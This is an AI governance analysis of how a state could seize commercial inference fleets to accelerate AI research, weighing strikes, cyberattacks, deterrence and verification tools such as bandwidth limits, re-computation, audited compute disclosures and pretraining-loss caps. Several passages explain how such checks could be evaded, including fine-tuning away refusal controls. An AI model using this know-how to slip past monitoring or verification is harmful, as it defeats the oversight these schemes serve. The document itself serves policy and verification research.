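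The simulation suggests that strikes would delay superintelligence by one to five years, though no strike in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three. A country could shorten the delay by giving its leading developer 90 percent of its surviving chips and moving them all to research. This nearly canceled the effect of hitting data centers and factories together. After some of the smaller strikes, the leading developer might even have more chips than it would have had in peacetime.

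These results depend heavily on the assumption that better software keeps accelerating AI research. They also cover only strikes on chips and the factories that make them, not attacks on people or the wider economy. Investors might refuse to finance data centers that an enemy keeps bombing, which would lengthen the delay unless the government paid. Still, the simulation gives a plausible reason to expect strikes to delay a project without ending it.

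### Why a commercial fleet is a harder target

It is easier to imagine the threat of strikes deterring a training run than deterring inference. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the threat as cyberattacks on data centers, or physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that frontier training needs. A large training run uses closely linked chips, often at one site or a few, whereas inference can continue wherever enough chips remain to hold the model.

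A project that mostly needs inference could therefore lose a lot of chips and keep going. If a strike destroyed 90 percent of a fleet running 4 million copies, the remaining chips could run 400,000, forty times as many agents as OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem. Research that depends on experiments would slow down more. Under the standard formula with both exponents at 0.5, losing half of all the project's chips would halve its pace. But the state could take chips from other companies. At the end of 2025, the other four large American developers had about 2.5 times as many as OpenAI.

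The simulation treats seizing those chips as a country's response to an attack. A state that had already taken over every large fleet couldn't respond this way, so strikes would slow it more than the simulation implies. A state that had taken over only one company would still have most of the chips left to seize. Hitting chip factories, the most effective early strike in the simulation, would have little effect on a project that planned to finish within a year using chips already installed.

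An attack would also do much more harm to civilians than one on a dedicated research site, because the cloud data centers that OpenAI and Anthropic rely on often also serve hospitals, banks and government offices. International law forbids attacks on civilian objects. A data center used for military purposes can become a lawful target, but attacking it is still illegal if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Governments would argue over whether research on AI models counted as a military purpose. If the state had cut customers off from the AI service completely, fewer civilians would depend on it than under rationing, and the attacker could cite the cutoff to argue that the attack was lawful.

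A Chinese strike would have to hit more sites than an American one, on another continent and with forces less able to operate far from home. Damaging the factories that supply American companies would also hurt China, which still relies heavily on Nvidia chips. The simulation's author considers a Chinese first strike almost infeasible. An American strike on China would be somewhat easier but would still mean bombing dozens of sites in a nuclear-armed country.

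### Could cyberattacks do it more quietly?

Cyberattacks would carry less risk of open war. They could interrupt a data center's operations, damage its equipment, or corrupt the project's software and data. MIRI doubts that any of these would stop a determined state. Developers who discover a corrupted training run can return to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. A fleet with several kinds of chips and several operators would be harder to attack all at once, and operators could cut the power to affected machines before the damage spread.

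Because the model's weights don't change, a rival has no training run to corrupt, and the operator can restore the model from a backup. The project would be most vulnerable to doubts about its results. If researchers discovered an intruder, they might have to recheck weeks of findings before building on them. This could delay a hurried project considerably, but the rival would struggle to estimate the delay.

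In the two tabletop exercises MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret. Both still made progress, but more slowly. The sample is small, and players don't face real consequences, but the result fits the other evidence on sabotage, which suggests that a rival could slow a project if it acted repeatedly. MIRI questions whether delay alone would deter a state that hoped to gain lasting dominance. To deter such a state, a rival might have to threaten assets unrelated to AI, which would carry a greater risk of escalation.

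### Enough time to respond?

American negotiators wanted Iran's breakout time to be a full year, even with inspectors at the enrichment plants. With a leading developer's help, a state using a commandeered fleet would need an estimated 4 to 7 months to make a year of ordinary software progress, or 13 to 22 months if half the gains fail at full size.

Suppose a rival needs two months to learn that a fleet has moved to research and another month to confirm it and decide how to respond. It would then have one month left to act in the fastest of these cases and 19 months in the slowest. If AI had fully automated the research, the same progress could take two months, and the rival would still be gathering evidence when the state finished. These figures cover only the time needed to improve the software, and the state might need longer to turn it into a weapon. That would give the rival more time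 to act, but by then strikes on chips could no longer undo what the state had learned.

AI agents may solve a narrow problem before a rival can react. Anthropic's agents found the attack on HAWK in about 60 hours. If a state found a comparable weakness in a cipher that its rival used, the rival would be unlikely to hear of the work before it was done. The rival's best protection would be to replace vulnerable systems in advance, which doesn't require detecting the project.

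### Two ways to be wrong

A rival could miss a real breakout or attack a company that was only serving its customers. Better instruments can reduce both errors when the cause is random noise. Kimpson and colleagues combined many five-minute readings into a test designed to keep the chance of a false alarm at about 0.1 percent however long an inspector watches. But the test protects only against the kind of noise they simulated. They warn that large batches of ordinary inference may have the same rhythm as training, and a site doing such work could trigger the alarm repeatedly.

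False alarms also matter more when breakouts are rare. Suppose a government thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a particular fleet is being used for a breakout. It sees a sign, such as a sudden drop in service, that would accompany 90 percent of real breakouts but also occurs in 5 percent of ordinary cases. The chance of a breakout rises to only about 15 percent, so most such alarms would be false.

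Whether 15 percent is enough to justify an attack depends on what the government fears. Let C be the cost of attacking, L the loss if the breakout succeeds, and d the share of that danger the attack would remove. On average, attacking does less harm than waiting if the probability of a real breakout is above

C ÷ (d × L)

If an attack would do a tenth as much harm to the government as a rival's breakout and remove half the danger, the threshold for attacking is 20 percent, and the government should wait. If leaders believe that a breakout would mean permanent subjugation, they may put the harm from attacking at only a hundredth of the harm from a breakout. The threshold then falls to 2 percent, and they would attack on the same evidence. MIRI notes that deep uncertainty could make governments cautious or push them toward worst-case thinking. In this calculation, which way they go depends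 mostly on L, the loss from a breakout, which nobody can measure. Restraint makes more sense when an attack would be less effective. If it would do a tenth as much harm as a breakout but remove only a tenth of the danger, the threshold is 100 percent.

In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly because their intelligence agencies had wrongly concluded that it had active weapons programs. A commercial AI fleet would be harder to judge in one respect, because it has the equipment for a breakout whether or not one is under way. Inspectors who find no centrifuges can report that a country isn't enriching uranium, but they would find the chips and models needed for a breakout at every large AI company.

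Waiting for better evidence can also make a strike less effective. In the strike simulation, destroying chip factories causes the most delay early on, before anyone has seen a dangerous model. By the time the evidence is stronger, the chips are already in place. A government that expects to fight eventually therefore has a reason to attack while it is still unsure. Its rival can foresee this and may move its AI work to protected or military sites, which would look like preparation for a breakout. An attack based on a false alarm could even cause a breakout, because the simplest way for the victim to recover would be to take over its remaining commercial chips and use them all for AI research.

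## What rules and inspections would cover this route?

Most AI law applies only after a developer has trained a large model. For years a model's performance rose with the computing power used to train it, as Ord explains, so regulators could use training compute to identify the most capable models and exempt smaller developers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and gives its developer extra duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A 2023 federal order also required reports above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

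In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the European threshold, the revoked order and Britain's emerging rules, and found that none of them imposes any duty on inference. SB 53 goes slightly further by requiring the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, but it doesn't limit what those models may work on or how many copies may run. The European threshold may also miss capable models. Ansari notes that a system that uses inference heavily may need only 10^24 FLOP of training to reach an ability that would otherwise take 10^26.

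These laws also bind companies, but a government would be running the breakout. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and a government that can commandeer a fleet can probably exempt itself from its own reporting rules. Domestic law could still help by requiring companies to keep records and admit auditors before any breakout begins. Forbidding a breakout would require an agreement between states.

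### Why an "inference only" check would pass the fleet

One way to stop large training runs is to restrict data centers to running existing models, which is called inference. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could enforce a temporary pause by making companies spend all of their computing power on inference. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, writes that inspectors would have to confirm that the chips they monitor do only inference, and only with permitted models. Lui considers this arguably easier than checking that training stays within agreed limits, but warns against putting most technical and political effort into it.

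One simple check limits the bandwidth between chips. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors allow very fast links within each group of 128 chips but only slow links between groups. The slow links have enough capacity to carry text but not to train one model across many groups.

A group of chips needs far more bandwidth to help train a model than to run one. In the worked example, 128 chips run about 4,900 copies of a model, which together write less than a megabyte of text per second. If prompts are 25 times as long as answers, the group needs about 20 megabytes per second for both. To help train a model with a trillion weights, the group would have to send a proposed change to every weight, which comes to about 2 terabytes at two bytes each. At 20 megabytes per second, one update would take 28 hours, and training takes many thousands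 of updates. Engineers can compress the updates or send them less often, so inspectors would need a wide margin.

Research agents would pass this check easily, because they exchange text as customers do. Much of the small-run case would also pass, since a group of 128 chips can train a small model without using any other chips. At the training speed assumed earlier, such a group completes about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP in a month, and it could repeat the distillation of DeepSeek's R1 into a 32-billion-weight model in about eight hours. OpenAI's customer chips would form about 6,800 of these groups, enough to test thousands of training ideas at once.

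Re-computation is a stricter check. The operator records each prompt, the model that answered it and the random numbers used to choose each word. An inspector reruns a sample of these jobs on a trusted computer and compares the results. If 1 percent of the records are false, rerunning 500 random jobs has a 99 percent chance of exposing at least one. The records must also account for nearly all the chips' time, since an operator could otherwise omit forbidden work. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* combines re-computation with bandwidth limits and regular erasure of the chips' storage, which would destroy any half-trained model.

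Together, these measures could catch even small training runs, but they would not catch a breakout that leaves the weights unchanged. When agents running on a permitted model design a better one, their output does come from the permitted model, so an inspector could rerun every job and find every record correct.

### Counting inference

A regulator could require a report or a license for inference above a certain amount. Companies already count tokens to bill their customers, so measuring it would add little cost, but choosing the amount would be hard. The fleet in the worked example performs 10^25 operations, the European threshold for training, every 11 hours. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. If their model had 100 billion active parameters, writing that text took about 2.6 × 10^22 operations, or about 1/400 of the European threshold, though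 reading prompts and messages would add to this. If a regulator kept lowering a limit on a company's total inference, the limit would interrupt ordinary service long before it prevented a project of that size.

Limits on each request wouldn't help much, because thousands of agents could each stay below them. A limit on each customer or project makes more sense. Ansari discusses proposals for cloud companies to verify the identity of customers who train advanced models, as banks do with theirs, and thinks the same duty could in principle extend to inference. Cloud companies would then have to sort through enormous numbers of small, automated requests. Such a rule could expose a private group or foreign buyer renting a research workforce, but it would expose a government only if the cloud company reported to someone outside that government.

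Some alternatives are less targeted. A cap on all civilian computing power would leave less for a state to commandeer, but it would burden every user. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* argues that taxes on tokens and moratoriums on data centers have significant downsides, and recommends a hard cap on the computing power that AI companies use for internal research.

### Looking at a sample of the work

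To learn how a fleet is being used, inspectors would have to look at what its models are doing, but a small sample would be enough. If they drew 1,000 jobs at random, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its size, and judged whether each was AI research, they could estimate the share of the fleet doing AI research to within about 3 percentage points. This would hold whether the fleet had handled a million jobs that day or a billion. Even if they misjudged one job in ten, a real jump from 5 percent to 50 percent would still be visible, as a jump from 14 percent to 50 percent.

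This works best with re-computation, which shows that the text came from the chips. One clear drawback is that inspectors would read private material. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the possibility that an AI system trusted by both sides could check complex claims without revealing the information behind them, but this depends on favorable advances in AI.

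Reading samples of the agents' text could also expose a narrow military project that rules about AI research wouldn't cover. A state could use the whole fleet to search for flaws in a rival's software or ciphers without breaking a limit on AI research. AI companies already screen customers' requests for signs of cyberattacks or biological weapons. A government in control of the fleet could turn that screening off, so outside inspectors would need their own access to the text.

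### Audited accounts and a cap on research

Larsen and Dean's proposal for audited disclosure comes closest to measuring what matters for this route. Each company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long, which model ran and whether the output later went into training. AI classifiers and people would sort the jobs by purpose, and an outside auditor would check the result. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly selected projects that it had not counted as capabilities research.

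Capabilities research is work that makes AI more capable. In this proposal it includes experimenting on algorithms and data, producing and filtering training data, training stronger models, and running any internal inference that supports these activities. Research agents therefore count toward the total even if nobody changes a model's weights.

Larsen and Dean would then cap this total. They roughly estimate that capping it at 15 percent of each company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to adopt a more durable policy. Under the cap, companies would lose much of their research. Customers might benefit, since companies could use the freed chips to serve them.

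Larsen and Dean don't consider the basic version of their method robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6 percent of a company's total computing power, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities research might really be using 21 percent, which would weaken the slowdown but not eliminate it.

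An error of 6 percent on OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 comes to about 104,000 H100-equivalents. By the earlier estimates, those chips could run about 190,000 agents with the longest contexts, or complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in four weeks. Audits with this error could reveal that a state had taken over most of a fleet, but not that it was running a smaller project within one.

Audits would give rivals more time to respond to a large diversion. If a state moved OpenAI's entire customer share to research, the change would be about eight times the auditors' error and should appear in the next two-week report. The previous estimate assumed a rival would need two months to learn that a fleet had moved and one more to confirm it. If audits cut the two months to two weeks, then in the fastest case for today's models the rival would have two and a half months to act instead of one.

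The cap moves chips from research to customers, which has the side effect of enlarging the fleet that a state could later commandeer. Larsen and Dean's illustration of a company after reallocation gives capabilities research 19 percent of the computing power and customers 51 percent. Redirecting the customers' share would multiply research computing by 3.7, compared with 1.3 in their illustration without reallocation. The state would end up with no more research computing than it could have had without the cap, but the increase would be larger, and rivals still observing the cap would be further behind.

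Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a rule should slow research as well as training. If the rule delays only training runs, better methods accumulate unused, which Lifland calls a software overhang. Somebody could steal those methods or apply them all at once when training resumes, so a state preparing a breakout would want such a stockpile.

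Another option is to restrict which models may do research. Under the deployment lags described in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), companies could use only models above a minimum age for AI research. A nine-month lag in December 2026 would limit them to models from about March or earlier, before the sharp rise in automated research at Anthropic. This would make each copy less useful without reducing the number of copies. In the article's assessment, caps are similar to lags or slightly better, and combining the two would be ideal. Lags are no easier to verify than caps, because auditors must still account for all of a company's chips and confirm that none is running a newer model for research.

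### When does inference count as AI research?

Larsen and Dean acknowledge that capabilities research is hard to define precisely. They include all work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't make AI much more capable through internal work that the definition leaves out.

A borderline case shows how difficult this is. A software firm pays for a coding agent and asks it to speed up an open-source library that splits AI training across many chips. The agent finds a change that makes training 5 percent faster. A leading AI company downloads the new version and uses it to train its next model.

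Under Larsen and Dean's categories, the agent's session counts as serving customers because an outside firm paid for it. If an employee of the AI company had asked for the same change, the session would count as capabilities research, although the chips would have done the same work with the same benefit. Lifland recognizes this problem and wants auditors to check that models sold to outsiders aren't doing AI research that then gets back to the company.

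The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues regulates work by its subject and effect instead of by customer. It restricts improvements in training methods that would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed. A 5 percent saving is not dramatic, so the session would probably be legal. But a hundred such savings multiplied together would make training about 130 times as efficient. With a hundredfold gain, a state could match a leading model by training on about a thousand chips for a month.

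Restricting all work on training libraries would avoid that problem but affect many harmless users. A hospital that trains a model to read X-rays may use the same library as a company building a general-purpose model.

A rule meant to detect a breakout can allow some ambiguity, because scale helps auditors distinguish a hundred thousand agents working on training methods around the clock from one routine session on a training library. Auditors could ignore small jobs and classify the rest by subject, who receives the results and whether the results enter a training run. They would also have to group related jobs, or a large project could pass as many small ones. A precise cap of 15 percent is harder to enforce, because a company near the limit would have good reason to dispute every borderline case.

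### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based on the model instead of the chips. Developers would agree not to go below a certain level of pretraining loss, possibly combined with other measurements, until they met a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity (OpenAI's measure of loss) of about 0.68 to 0.7. An auditor could check compliance by testing the model on text it had never seen.

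Negotiators might have little time to choose a level. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Crossing Pachocki's range would have taken 11 months at the old pace but would take about seven weeks at the new one.

Companies would also need a common measure of loss. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.0. If one model treats the word as a single token and the other splits it in two, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.5. Measuring loss per character on the same text would solve this.

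Cheating on a loss limit is a harder problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that somebody could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its measured loss could stay above the limit. They think loss limits would be good but less effective than other proposals, and could be one part of a larger set of rules.

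Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic expects companies would respond to such a limit by trying to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and would use the wait to find better training methods.

A state using a commandeered fleet could run a finished model and also improve it through later training. Running the model leaves its pretraining loss unchanged, and the gain from GPT-4o to o3 shows how much later training can improve a model at almost the same loss. A limit on pretraining loss would therefore miss nearly all of this route. It would apply only if the state eventually pretrained a stronger model.

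### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers more of the route, because it restricts research as well as training. Its training limits are far lower than those in current law, and the small-run case would violate several of them.

| Training | Rule | Example from the small-run case |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Distilling R1 into a 32-billion-weight model, about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP |
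| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the run, which may use only listed methods | One month of training on 128 chips, about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Matching a leading model after a tenfold efficiency gain, about 10^25 FLOP |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned | 196 rounds of practice, about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP |

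Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared and monitored site. A cluster of 16 H100s needs about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Inspectors could use cameras, power measurements, bandwidth limits and re-computation. They could also carry out up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, and the host would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both have to agree to each challenge inspection, so either could block an inspection of itself.

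The research ban covers better methods for training general-purpose AI, training spread across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations.

The draft is less clear about improving a model without training it. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes methods that don't change the weights, such as prompting, but its commentary would extend the research ban to better algorithms for inference. Better agent software is one of the main ways to improve a model without changing its weights, so negotiators would need to settle whether the ban covers it.

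Enforcement is also weakest in that case. Scher and colleagues say that verifying that nobody is creating a new model is much easier than verifying that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research. They thought the models that existed in August 2025 were not obviously capable of substantially advancing the creation of superintelligence. A year later, AI was completing 26 percent of Anthropic's research work with only high-level supervision, so the draft's easier task of checking for new models was already becoming out of date.

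As a fallback, if the treaty's technical body decides that inspectors can't adequately rule out prohibited work on some chips, the owner must switch them off. Applying this rule to every large inference fleet would close the route, but it would also end the AI services that the treaty is meant to preserve.

### How ready are the tools?

Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference from 1 (a major provider already uses the technology) to 4 (the technology is an academic idea). Fifteen received a 1. That rating means only that the basic technology exists, and a regulator may still be unable to rely on it. The rating also assumes that the company running the model cooperates and that its users have low or medium ability to evade controls.

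None of the twenty was rated adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, as it would in a breakout. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests designing models to refuse to violate international agreements, and says this is probably feasible for current models after a few years of work. Ansari finds that fine-tuning, a small amount of further training, can remove such controls. The ratings are one researcher's judgments, although a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

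Inspection tools are at different stages of development. Bandwidth limits probably need only physical access to the chips and minor changes to existing equipment. A tamper-resistant device beside each chip could compare the chip's memory with the job its owner declared, and engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years. Re-computation needs a computer center that both governments trust with their secrets. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* reports no known prototype that meets its requirements, and leaves open whether governments could introduce such checks quickly. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, concludes that the technical tools aren't ready, so governments that agreed to halt training now would probably have to switch off data centers and check compliance with inspectors and satellites.

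*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion: even under pessimistic assumptions, states could probably verify many AI agreements without speculative technology. Some agreements would need only existing hardware, while others would need major investment. This is compatible with Ansari's result because, although a state may be able to defeat any single technical control on machines it runs, inspectors can also count chips, question staff and ask to see the work.

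AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China rely on human auditors now, giving them comprehensive access to major AI companies. Auditors suit the inference route better than most technical checks. An auditor who can read the agents' instructions can usually distinguish research agents from customers' agents, which is impossible with a power meter.

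### Secrets, privacy and ordinary users

Companies and governments would resist that much access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, an evaluator it had invited, found most informative. Inspectors from a rival country would see methods that could help their own country build stronger models, so an inspection meant to prevent one country's breakout could make another's easier. The MIRI draft forbids inspectors from taking storage devices or data away from training sites. It also allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at the most sensitive facilities, where a government would be most likely to hide a project.

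Monitoring inference also affects far more people than monitoring training. Ansari notes that checking individual requests directly affects users' privacy, and that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology. Some customers buy AI services on the condition that the provider keeps no copy of their conversations. Larsen and Dean's logs would record how many tokens these customers used but not the text, so auditors would know less about what the part of the fleet serving them was doing.

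The burden on customers depends on whether inspectors measure the fleet as a whole or monitor each user. Anthropic has about 40 million smaller customers. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of them each month, 40,000 innocent customers would have to explain themselves or lose access. Inspectors could use a random sample of 1,000 jobs to detect that half of a fleet had moved to AI research, and they wouldn't have to accuse anyone. For this kind of breakout, governments would therefore get more from sampling the fleet than from monitoring individual customers, which is better suited to finding criminals and terrorists.

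A host government could still expel the inspectors. North Korea did so in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the following month. Expelling auditors from an AI company would alert rivals at the start of the project rather than two months later.
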